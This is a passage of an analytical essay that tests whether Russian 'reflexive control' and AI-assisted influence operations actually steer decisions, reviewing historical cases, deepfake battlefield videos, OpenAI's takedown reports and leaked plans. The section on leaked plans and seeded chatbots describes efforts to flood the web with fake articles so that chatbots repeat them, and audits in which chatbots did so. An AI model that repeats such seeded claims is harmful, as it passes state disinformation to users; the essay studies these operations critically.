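The first step is to profile the target. Andrei Il'nitskiy, a researcher at the Defence Ministry's Military University, writes in *Ensuring Agency in the Gray Zone* (2026) that AI can analyse people's psychological and emotional profiles, but he gives this one sentence and no example. Burenok expects AI to forecast an adversary's actions from large amounts of varied data. But he also thought that combat situations do not repeat themselves, and he listed modelling human reasoning among the problems developers had yet to solve. His list also included conversation between specialists and machines in natural language, which chatbots can now manage. Predicting what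 a particular general will do is harder to practise, because he makes few major decisions and the enemy sees only some of them.

AI could plausibly help most with composing messages. Il'nitskiy expects it to generate personalised content, and Tikhanychev notes that software can already imitate a voice. He considers such deepfakes technically challenging but simple in method. He thinks the hard part is calculating which false picture would lead a headquarters to the intended decision. Generating more messages does not solve that problem unless the sender can tell which of them would work.

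Burenok mentions bots as a means of delivery, while Tikhanychev matches the channel to the target. On the battlefield, the sender would use mainly visual tricks, possibly including augmented reality, against sensors and their operators. Against a headquarters, he would distort the information its software processes, and at the strategic level he would add news media and social networks. Neither author measures how often targets act on what they receive.

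Russian writers pay the least attention to how AI could help the sender read the enemy's response. Tikhanychev wants the sender to forecast the effect of a distortion and analyse the result, and he suggests machine learning based on records of earlier situations. To learn how deception affects decisions, such a system would need past cases with known outcomes, and he doesn't say where these would come from. Many writers in Puranen and Kukkola's survey expect AI to improve reconnaissance, which would show whether the enemy had moved but not whether the message caused the move.

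Tikhanychev thinks a carefully calculated distortion might go undetected by the usual checks, such as comparing independent sources or discarding abnormal readings. He also proposes AI as the remedy, citing methods that make image-recognition systems harder to fool. So the advantage Leonenko saw for the target in 1995 remains, and these articles don't show whether AI will help the deceiver more than the target.

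### "Mental war"

Il'nitskiy is better known for the idea of "mental war", which he set out in *Military Thought* in 2021. It is much broader than reflexive control. He defines it as coordinated action to "occupy" an opponent's consciousness, paralyse his will, demoralise his society and destroy its moral foundations. He distinguishes three levels. Information war, at the tactical level, manipulates facts. Cognitive operations, at the operational level, change how people perceive and think. Mental war, at the strategic level, reshapes a society's worldview and identity over a long period, often with effects that appear only generations later.

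Unlike reflexive control, mental war tries to change the opponent himself, and no single decision marks its success. That makes the claim very hard to test. If the effects take generations to appear, an analyst can't distinguish slow success from failure, or either from ordinary social change. Il'nitskiy compares the unclear state between war and peace to quantum superposition, but this metaphor doesn't help to measure anything.

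He writes mainly about what he believes the West is doing to Russia. As an adviser to the defence minister, he said in an interview quoted in SecurityLab's *The Global Internet War for Mentality* that the new kind of war aimed to destroy a society's self-consciousness. In 2026 he accused the West of using mental war for "digital colonisation" and called for a national strategy of mental security. He also wants Russia to outdo the West in mental war through endurance, will and concentration, and he does not mention AI at that point.

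### Foreign AI as a threat

Many Russian authors treat AI as something to defend against. Pantserev's 2021 article is about the "challenges and threats" that mental wars using AI pose to Russia. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security* describes a 2024 report by ten researchers from three countries on how malicious AI could affect the human psyche. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russian scholars see AI more as a threat than an opportunity. The last of their seven assumptions is that Russia's sovereignty extends into information space, which the state must defend against outsiders and control internally.

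Officials make a similar argument about chatbots. In 2024 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin told an international forum that ChatGPT and the Russian model GigaChat represented different understandings of good and evil. In March 2026 Russia proposed restricting foreign systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to protect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

In *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the analyst Anna Varfolomeeva connects this proposal to Russian military thought. She traces the policy to the Kremlin's reaction to the 2011 mass protests in Moscow and to the 2014 military doctrine. That doctrine listed information activity against the country's historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions as a military threat, especially when it targeted the young. In 2023, writers in *Military Thought* described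 a "mental sphere" in which people form their values and collective identity, and one article proposed training future officers to resist outside psychological influence. Varfolomeeva argues that people increasingly learn about the world through AI. In the terms of reflexive control, a chatbot becomes part of its user's filter, so whoever trains it may influence how the user judges everything else.

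Varfolomeeva also thinks the same doctrine guides Russian operations abroad, with the state protecting shared values at home while eroding them elsewhere. Her main textual evidence is a 2023 article in which three serving officers describe the goal of cognitive warfare as undermining trust in social processes and state institutions. The officers are defining cognitive warfare in general and do not say there that Russia should wage it, so, as with Chekinov and Bogdanov, their description of a threat is weak evidence of a plan. She leaves open whether Russian institutions coordinate these policies or share the same assumptions.

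The defensive side has at least produced a law. President Putin signed Russia's first federal AI law on 26 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* explains that the law covers models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and creates two official categories, "sovereign" and "national". To qualify for either, a model must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a government check against Russian law and traditional values. Developers who want official status have an incentive to be cautious, although the law does not dictate answers or list forbidden questions.

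Some nationalists want to go further. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the ideologue Konstantin Malofeev called in December 2025 for a Russian AI trained on Orthodox texts and a sixteenth-century book of household rules. He also wanted a special internet service to enforce "cognitive sovereignty".

Russia cannot yet build such systems entirely from its own technology. The law lets "national" models use foreign components with open licences, as long as a Russian developer controls them. In May 2026 Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops GigaChat, said it was looking for Chinese chips to run the model.

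## Has it been shown to steer decisions or win conflicts?

To show that reflexive control worked in a particular case, an analyst needs evidence that the sender chose beforehand which decision he wanted the target to make, that his message reached the person who made the decision, and that this person would probably have chosen differently without it.

The Allied deception before the Normandy landings of June 1944 nearly meets this standard. British planners specified in advance that they wanted Germany to keep its forces near Calais. Their double agents told German intelligence that the main attack would come there, and German commanders left strong forces in place for weeks after the real landing. Historians can compare the British plans with German reports and orders. The case shows that a sender can steer an enemy command, but it predates Lefebvre's theory by two decades. There is much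 less evidence for the cases that Thomas and others cite.

### The standard cases

In October 1993 opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the Russian parliament building. According to Thomas, the security services let protesters overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a staged conversation in which two officers discussed storming the building. One repeatedly told the other to get "the Chechen", meaning parliament's speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov, and to kill him if necessary. Within minutes Khasbulatov and the former vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, came out onto the balcony and asked the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station. This gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

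Thomas heard this story in Moscow in 1994 from an Interior Ministry lieutenant. He cites no document or recording, and no one inside the building who heard the broadcast. If the two leaders expected an assault at any moment, it is also odd that they sent their supporters across the city instead of keeping them close. They may have thought they were winning, since the protesters had just broken through the police lines. Even if the lieutenant was right, Yeltsin still needed tanks to take the building the next day.

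The story of the fake missiles comes from a 1999 article in the newspaper *Moskovskii komsomolets*. Soviet authorities reportedly paraded dummy intercontinental missiles with huge warheads, knowing that foreign attachés would report them, and planted more evidence for the intelligence services that investigated. They hoped Western scientists would waste years trying to copy technology that did not exist. The attachés surely saw the missiles, but Thomas names no laboratory that tried to copy them. If the West had believed in the missiles, it might also have built more of its own, which would not have helped Moscow.

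Some Russians believe the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield, was American reflexive control that lured the Soviet Union into a technological race and exhausted its economy. But in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig found from Soviet documents that Moscow quickly identified ways to avoid such a race and concentrated on missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could counter a shield. If so, Soviet leaders did not make the decision that Washington had supposedly chosen for them.

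The decoys in Kosovo are the best supported of these cases. In 1999 Yugoslav forces fooled NATO's sensors, and NATO aircraft attacked fake targets. The Yugoslavs intended this, and the false picture reached the people choosing targets, who would not knowingly have bombed a dummy tank. However, Thomas gives no evidence that the Yugoslavs were using Lefebvre's theory rather than ordinary maskirovka. The decoys saved some equipment, but Yugoslavia still withdrew its forces from Kosovo after 78 days of bombing.

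### The Sarajevo market

Thomas's most striking example is the explosion at a Sarajevo market in August 1995. News outlets reported within minutes that a Serbian mortar had killed the victims, and NATO began bombing Bosnian Serb forces two days later. Colonel Andrei Demurenko, the Russian chief of staff of the United Nations' Sarajevo sector, disputed the first reports. He thought someone had arranged the incident to mislead decision-makers and called it an excellent example of reflexive control. Thomas writes that crater analysis supported these doubts and that an American and a Canadian officer backed Demurenko.

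The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later reached the opposite conclusion. In its 2007 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević, it found that Bosnian Serb forces had fired the shell. Different judges made the same finding in the 2016 judgment against Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader. Both panels examined far more evidence than Thomas had in 2004, so their findings deserve more weight.

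Even without them, Demurenko's account would not show that reflexive control steered a decision. He said he was not claiming that the Serbs were innocent, and he did not identify anyone else as the culprit, so the sender is unknown and nobody can say what decision the sender intended.

### Western passivity after 2014

The best-known claim of strategic success concerns Ukraine and comes from Maria Snegovaya's 2015 report for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. According to the summary in NSI's *Putin's Information Warfare in Ukraine*, Russia used reflexive control to persuade the United States and its European allies to stay largely passive while it dismantled Ukraine. It sent soldiers without insignia, hid its aims, denied being a party to the conflict, threatened to use nuclear weapons and ran a global media campaign.

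Snegovaya's own concessions weaken the claim. She writes that Moscow was persuading the West to do "something its leaders mostly wanted to do in the first place", and that the techniques would have failed against leaders determined to stop Russia. She also found that Russia had not fundamentally changed popular or elite attitudes to its actions.

Western caution has simpler explanations. Ukraine was not a NATO member, Russia had nuclear weapons, and much of Europe bought Russian gas. President Obama argued in 2016 that Ukraine was a core interest for Russia but not for the United States, so Russia would always be willing to go further there. A leader can hold that view without believing any Russian lie. "Passive" is also too strong, since the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions in 2014.

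Russian messages may still have made inaction easier to defend. Measuring that effect would require records of a government that was close to acting and held back because of something Russia told it. Snegovaya's summary contains no such case.

### The expected collapse of 2022

The force Russia sent towards Kyiv in February 2022 was too small to take the city against sustained resistance, and Russia withdrew it about five weeks later. The plan made sense only if Ukraine's government and army were about to collapse.

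The French researcher Dimitri Minic links this expectation to a long-standing Russian belief that a state could largely bypass armed struggle by using indirect means. Puranen and Kukkola, who draw on Minic's work, report that before 2022 some Russian theorists thought information could have effects like those of conventional or even nuclear weapons. Some argued that manipulation, deception and surprise might make war itself unnecessary. But Puranen and Kukkola note that the armed forces kept buying weapons for high-technology limited wars and nuclear deterrence, so the theorists did not represent the whole institution.

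Faulty intelligence and a president surrounded by cautious subordinates could have produced the same plan without any theory. Even so, the invasion weakens the case for the theory. Russia had studied Ukraine closely for years, shared a language with much of its population and had agents inside its institutions. Since Moscow still misjudged Ukraine so badly, it is doubtful that it could model other opponents well enough to control them.

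DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes how pro-Russian hackers put a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy on a Ukrainian media website on 16 March 2022. In it he said he had resigned and fled Kyiv, and told the armed forces to surrender. Hackers also put the message in a television channel's on-screen news text. The operation is a fairly clean test because the intended decision was explicit. The message spread widely, but the army fought on. However, the video was badly made and obviously fake, so the result is weak evidence of how a good forgery would do.

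The theory's defenders reply that Russia has at least slowed Western aid, mainly by threatening escalation whenever governments discussed a new weapon. This is the strongest argument for a strategic effect. The decision Russia wanted is clear, its threats reached the people deciding, and some officials said they delayed partly because they feared escalation. But governments also worried about their own stockpiles, training and budgets, and they would have feared a nuclear power even if it had said nothing. They eventually sent tanks, long-range missiles and fighter aircraft, so the threats at most delayed the aid.

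How much credit the theory gets also depends on how broadly analysts define it. The Institute for the Study of War's *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare* (2025) traces Russia's "cognitive warfare" to Soviet reflexive control. It defines such warfare as influencing an opponent's reasoning and actions to reach strategic goals without fighting, or with less military effort than otherwise needed. Under that definition, a threat that delays one shipment of weapons counts as a success, even in a war in which Russia has suffered enormous losses.

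### AI videos of captured ground

Evidence about AI-assisted operations is easier to find, but most of it concerns the early stages of influence. Operators produce material, people see it, some of them change their minds, and a government may then act differently. Analysts can count videos and views fairly easily. They need an experiment or a good survey to detect changes of belief, and usually need internal government records to detect changes in state decisions.

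In September, Bern reported in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) that Russian sources were increasingly using AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim ground Russia had not taken. By November, the Institute for the Study of War had identified 35 such videos, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation. In one, a soldier waves a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillya, and the flag suddenly switches to its opposite edge. Ukrainian troops still held the city nearly three weeks after Putin announced its capture.

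The institute's Daniel Mealie called the videos part of a wider effort to make Russian victory look inevitable, but he also judged that individual units were making them on their own initiative. In June, RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported, the institute had suggested that the Kremlin wanted to use false claims about another city, Kostiantynivka, to pressure Western partners and win political concessions. None of these accounts includes an example of a government making a concession because of a falsely claimed capture.

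The clearest effect on decisions was inside the Russian army. A source told the *Financial Times* that officers reported false captures up the chain of command to Putin, and that staffs then wrote orders for troops who were no longer where they had reported being. In December, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) relayed a report that the army had removed a regimental commander for presenting altered videos as proof of advances. These units seem to have wanted credit or relief from pressure. They had no reason to want the mistaken orders that followed, so they misled their superiors without controlling them.

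### A fake email in Peru

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation that the company called "Dark Clark". Its operators used a fake persona, Mia Clark, to run a supposed research centre in Latin America. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread far enough to draw official denials.

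One episode comes closer to the definition of reflexive control than most of the famous cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have written to schools in May 2026 from a false address, posing as the education authority in Lima and telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR found a Peruvian newspaper report of one such event (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

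If the operators told the truth, they got a school to do what they wanted, and it probably would not have done so otherwise. But OpenAI warned that they also took credit for events they had not caused. The politician's suggestion was not a government decision, and a far-right politician may not have needed much persuading. AI also contributed little, since the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. NPR quotes a researcher who thinks this helped get them caught.

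OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. OpenAI had never rated an operation that high before. Category 6 includes operations that trigger a policy response. None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

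Other Russian operations have been less successful. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the main X account of "Stop News", an operation that used an AI newsreader, had 172 followers in August 2025. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos elsewhere or that the media had cited them. Another operation promoted a bogus research body, the International Burke Institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* calls the operation's reach modest and reports that OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category 3.

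OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. It finds that operations that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Soviet intelligence officers also planted stories in foreign newspapers.

### Leaked plans and seeded chatbots

Leaked documents show what Russian operators hope to achieve with AI. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that works for the Kremlin. According to a plan for Germany, the agency had created 200,000 web pages. The plan set monthly targets of editing 100 articles and using them to "train" six AI platforms. A proposal for Armenia described a copy of Wikipedia that would contain invented crimes by a leading politician and attract 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

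These figures are targets and output claims from a contractor with an interest in impressing its client. Baker and Bengani confirmed that 42 websites in the files existed. They also found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, which the hosting company had suspended. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the target of many false stories, won the June election decisively.

In *Russia’s AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook*, Siskind (2026) used leaked Russian documents to argue in September that the American elections in November were on course to be the next target. Mukhina (2026), in *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare*, reports a warning from the commander of Ukraine's drone forces that Russia is flooding chatbots with millions of fake articles. The number of articles does not show how often chatbots repeat them.

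Two audits from 2025 tried to measure how often chatbots repeat disinformation, and got very different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the pro-Russian Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated the claims about 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites.

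The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two audits' results. NewsGuard built its prompts around known falsehoods, and some imitated a user who wanted to spread one. Alyukov and colleagues found that the Pravda sites appeared mainly when the chatbots had few reliable sources on a subject, and concluded that this shortage mattered more than deliberate seeding. Neither audit measured how often real users ask such questions or what they do with the answers. The chatbots have also changed a great deal since the audits.

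There is better evidence that AI-written propaganda can change what people say they believe. Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested this on 8,221 Americans in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). About 24% of those who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read real covert propaganda and 44% of those who read a version written by GPT-3. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models write much better.

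However, the participants read the articles because researchers had asked them to, and they answered immediately afterwards. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied ordinary exposure by linking Americans' survey answers to their Twitter feeds in 2016. They found no measurable relationship between seeing posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency and people's attitudes, polarisation or votes. Text that is cheap to produce doesn't help an operator much if few people read it or most of its readers already agree. Changing a reader's opinion is also very different from changing a general's orders, and neither study tested effects on military decisions.

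### If success stays hidden

Supporters of the theory could object that outsiders would see mostly the failures. In Thomas's account, the sender keeps strictly secret which decision he wants the target to make, so the best operations would never be discovered.

Successful operations may be harder to discover than failed ones, which could make the success rate look lower than it is. Suppose a state runs 100 operations and 20 succeed. If outsiders discover 60% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, they will know of 48 failures and two successes, and will estimate a success rate of 4% when the true rate is 20%. But two known successes would also fit a state that succeeded only twice and had both operations exposed. Secrecy therefore makes the success rate less certain but cannot justify a high estimate.

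Secrets of this kind also tend to come out. The Social Design Agency has suffered several leaks, and OpenAI read the "Dark Clark" operators' reports to their superiors. Bernhard (2026) reported in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that a hack in November 2026 exposed the funders of John Mark Dougan, an American who spreads fake stories for Russia, and the extent of his work. The leaked plans and chats described here contain many targets for pages and visitors, but no record of a foreign government changing a decision because of these operations.

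Pîrlogeanu (2026), in *The Mechanism of Cognitive Warfare*, makes the related argument that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. He accepts that most information operations fail to persuade, but argues that their purpose is to exhaust people with constant, unpredictable threats until their judgement suffers, so null results like Eady's are to be expected. He admits that nobody has tested his sequence of stages on the populations he describes, and he proposes a measurement that could prove him wrong. Even a positive result would not be evidence of reflexive control, because showing that a population is exhausted does not show that it was steered towards a particular decision.

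If supporters blame every failure on poor execution and assume the successes are secret, no evidence can count against the theory. Specific claims are still testable. An army could write down the decision it wants from the opposing staffs in a war game, send a prepared information packet to a random half of them, and compare the two groups' orders. If the staffs that received the packet chose the intended option much more often, the result would meet all three conditions. Repeating the exercise with staffs that use AI to sort their information would show whether the software makes them easier or harder to steer.
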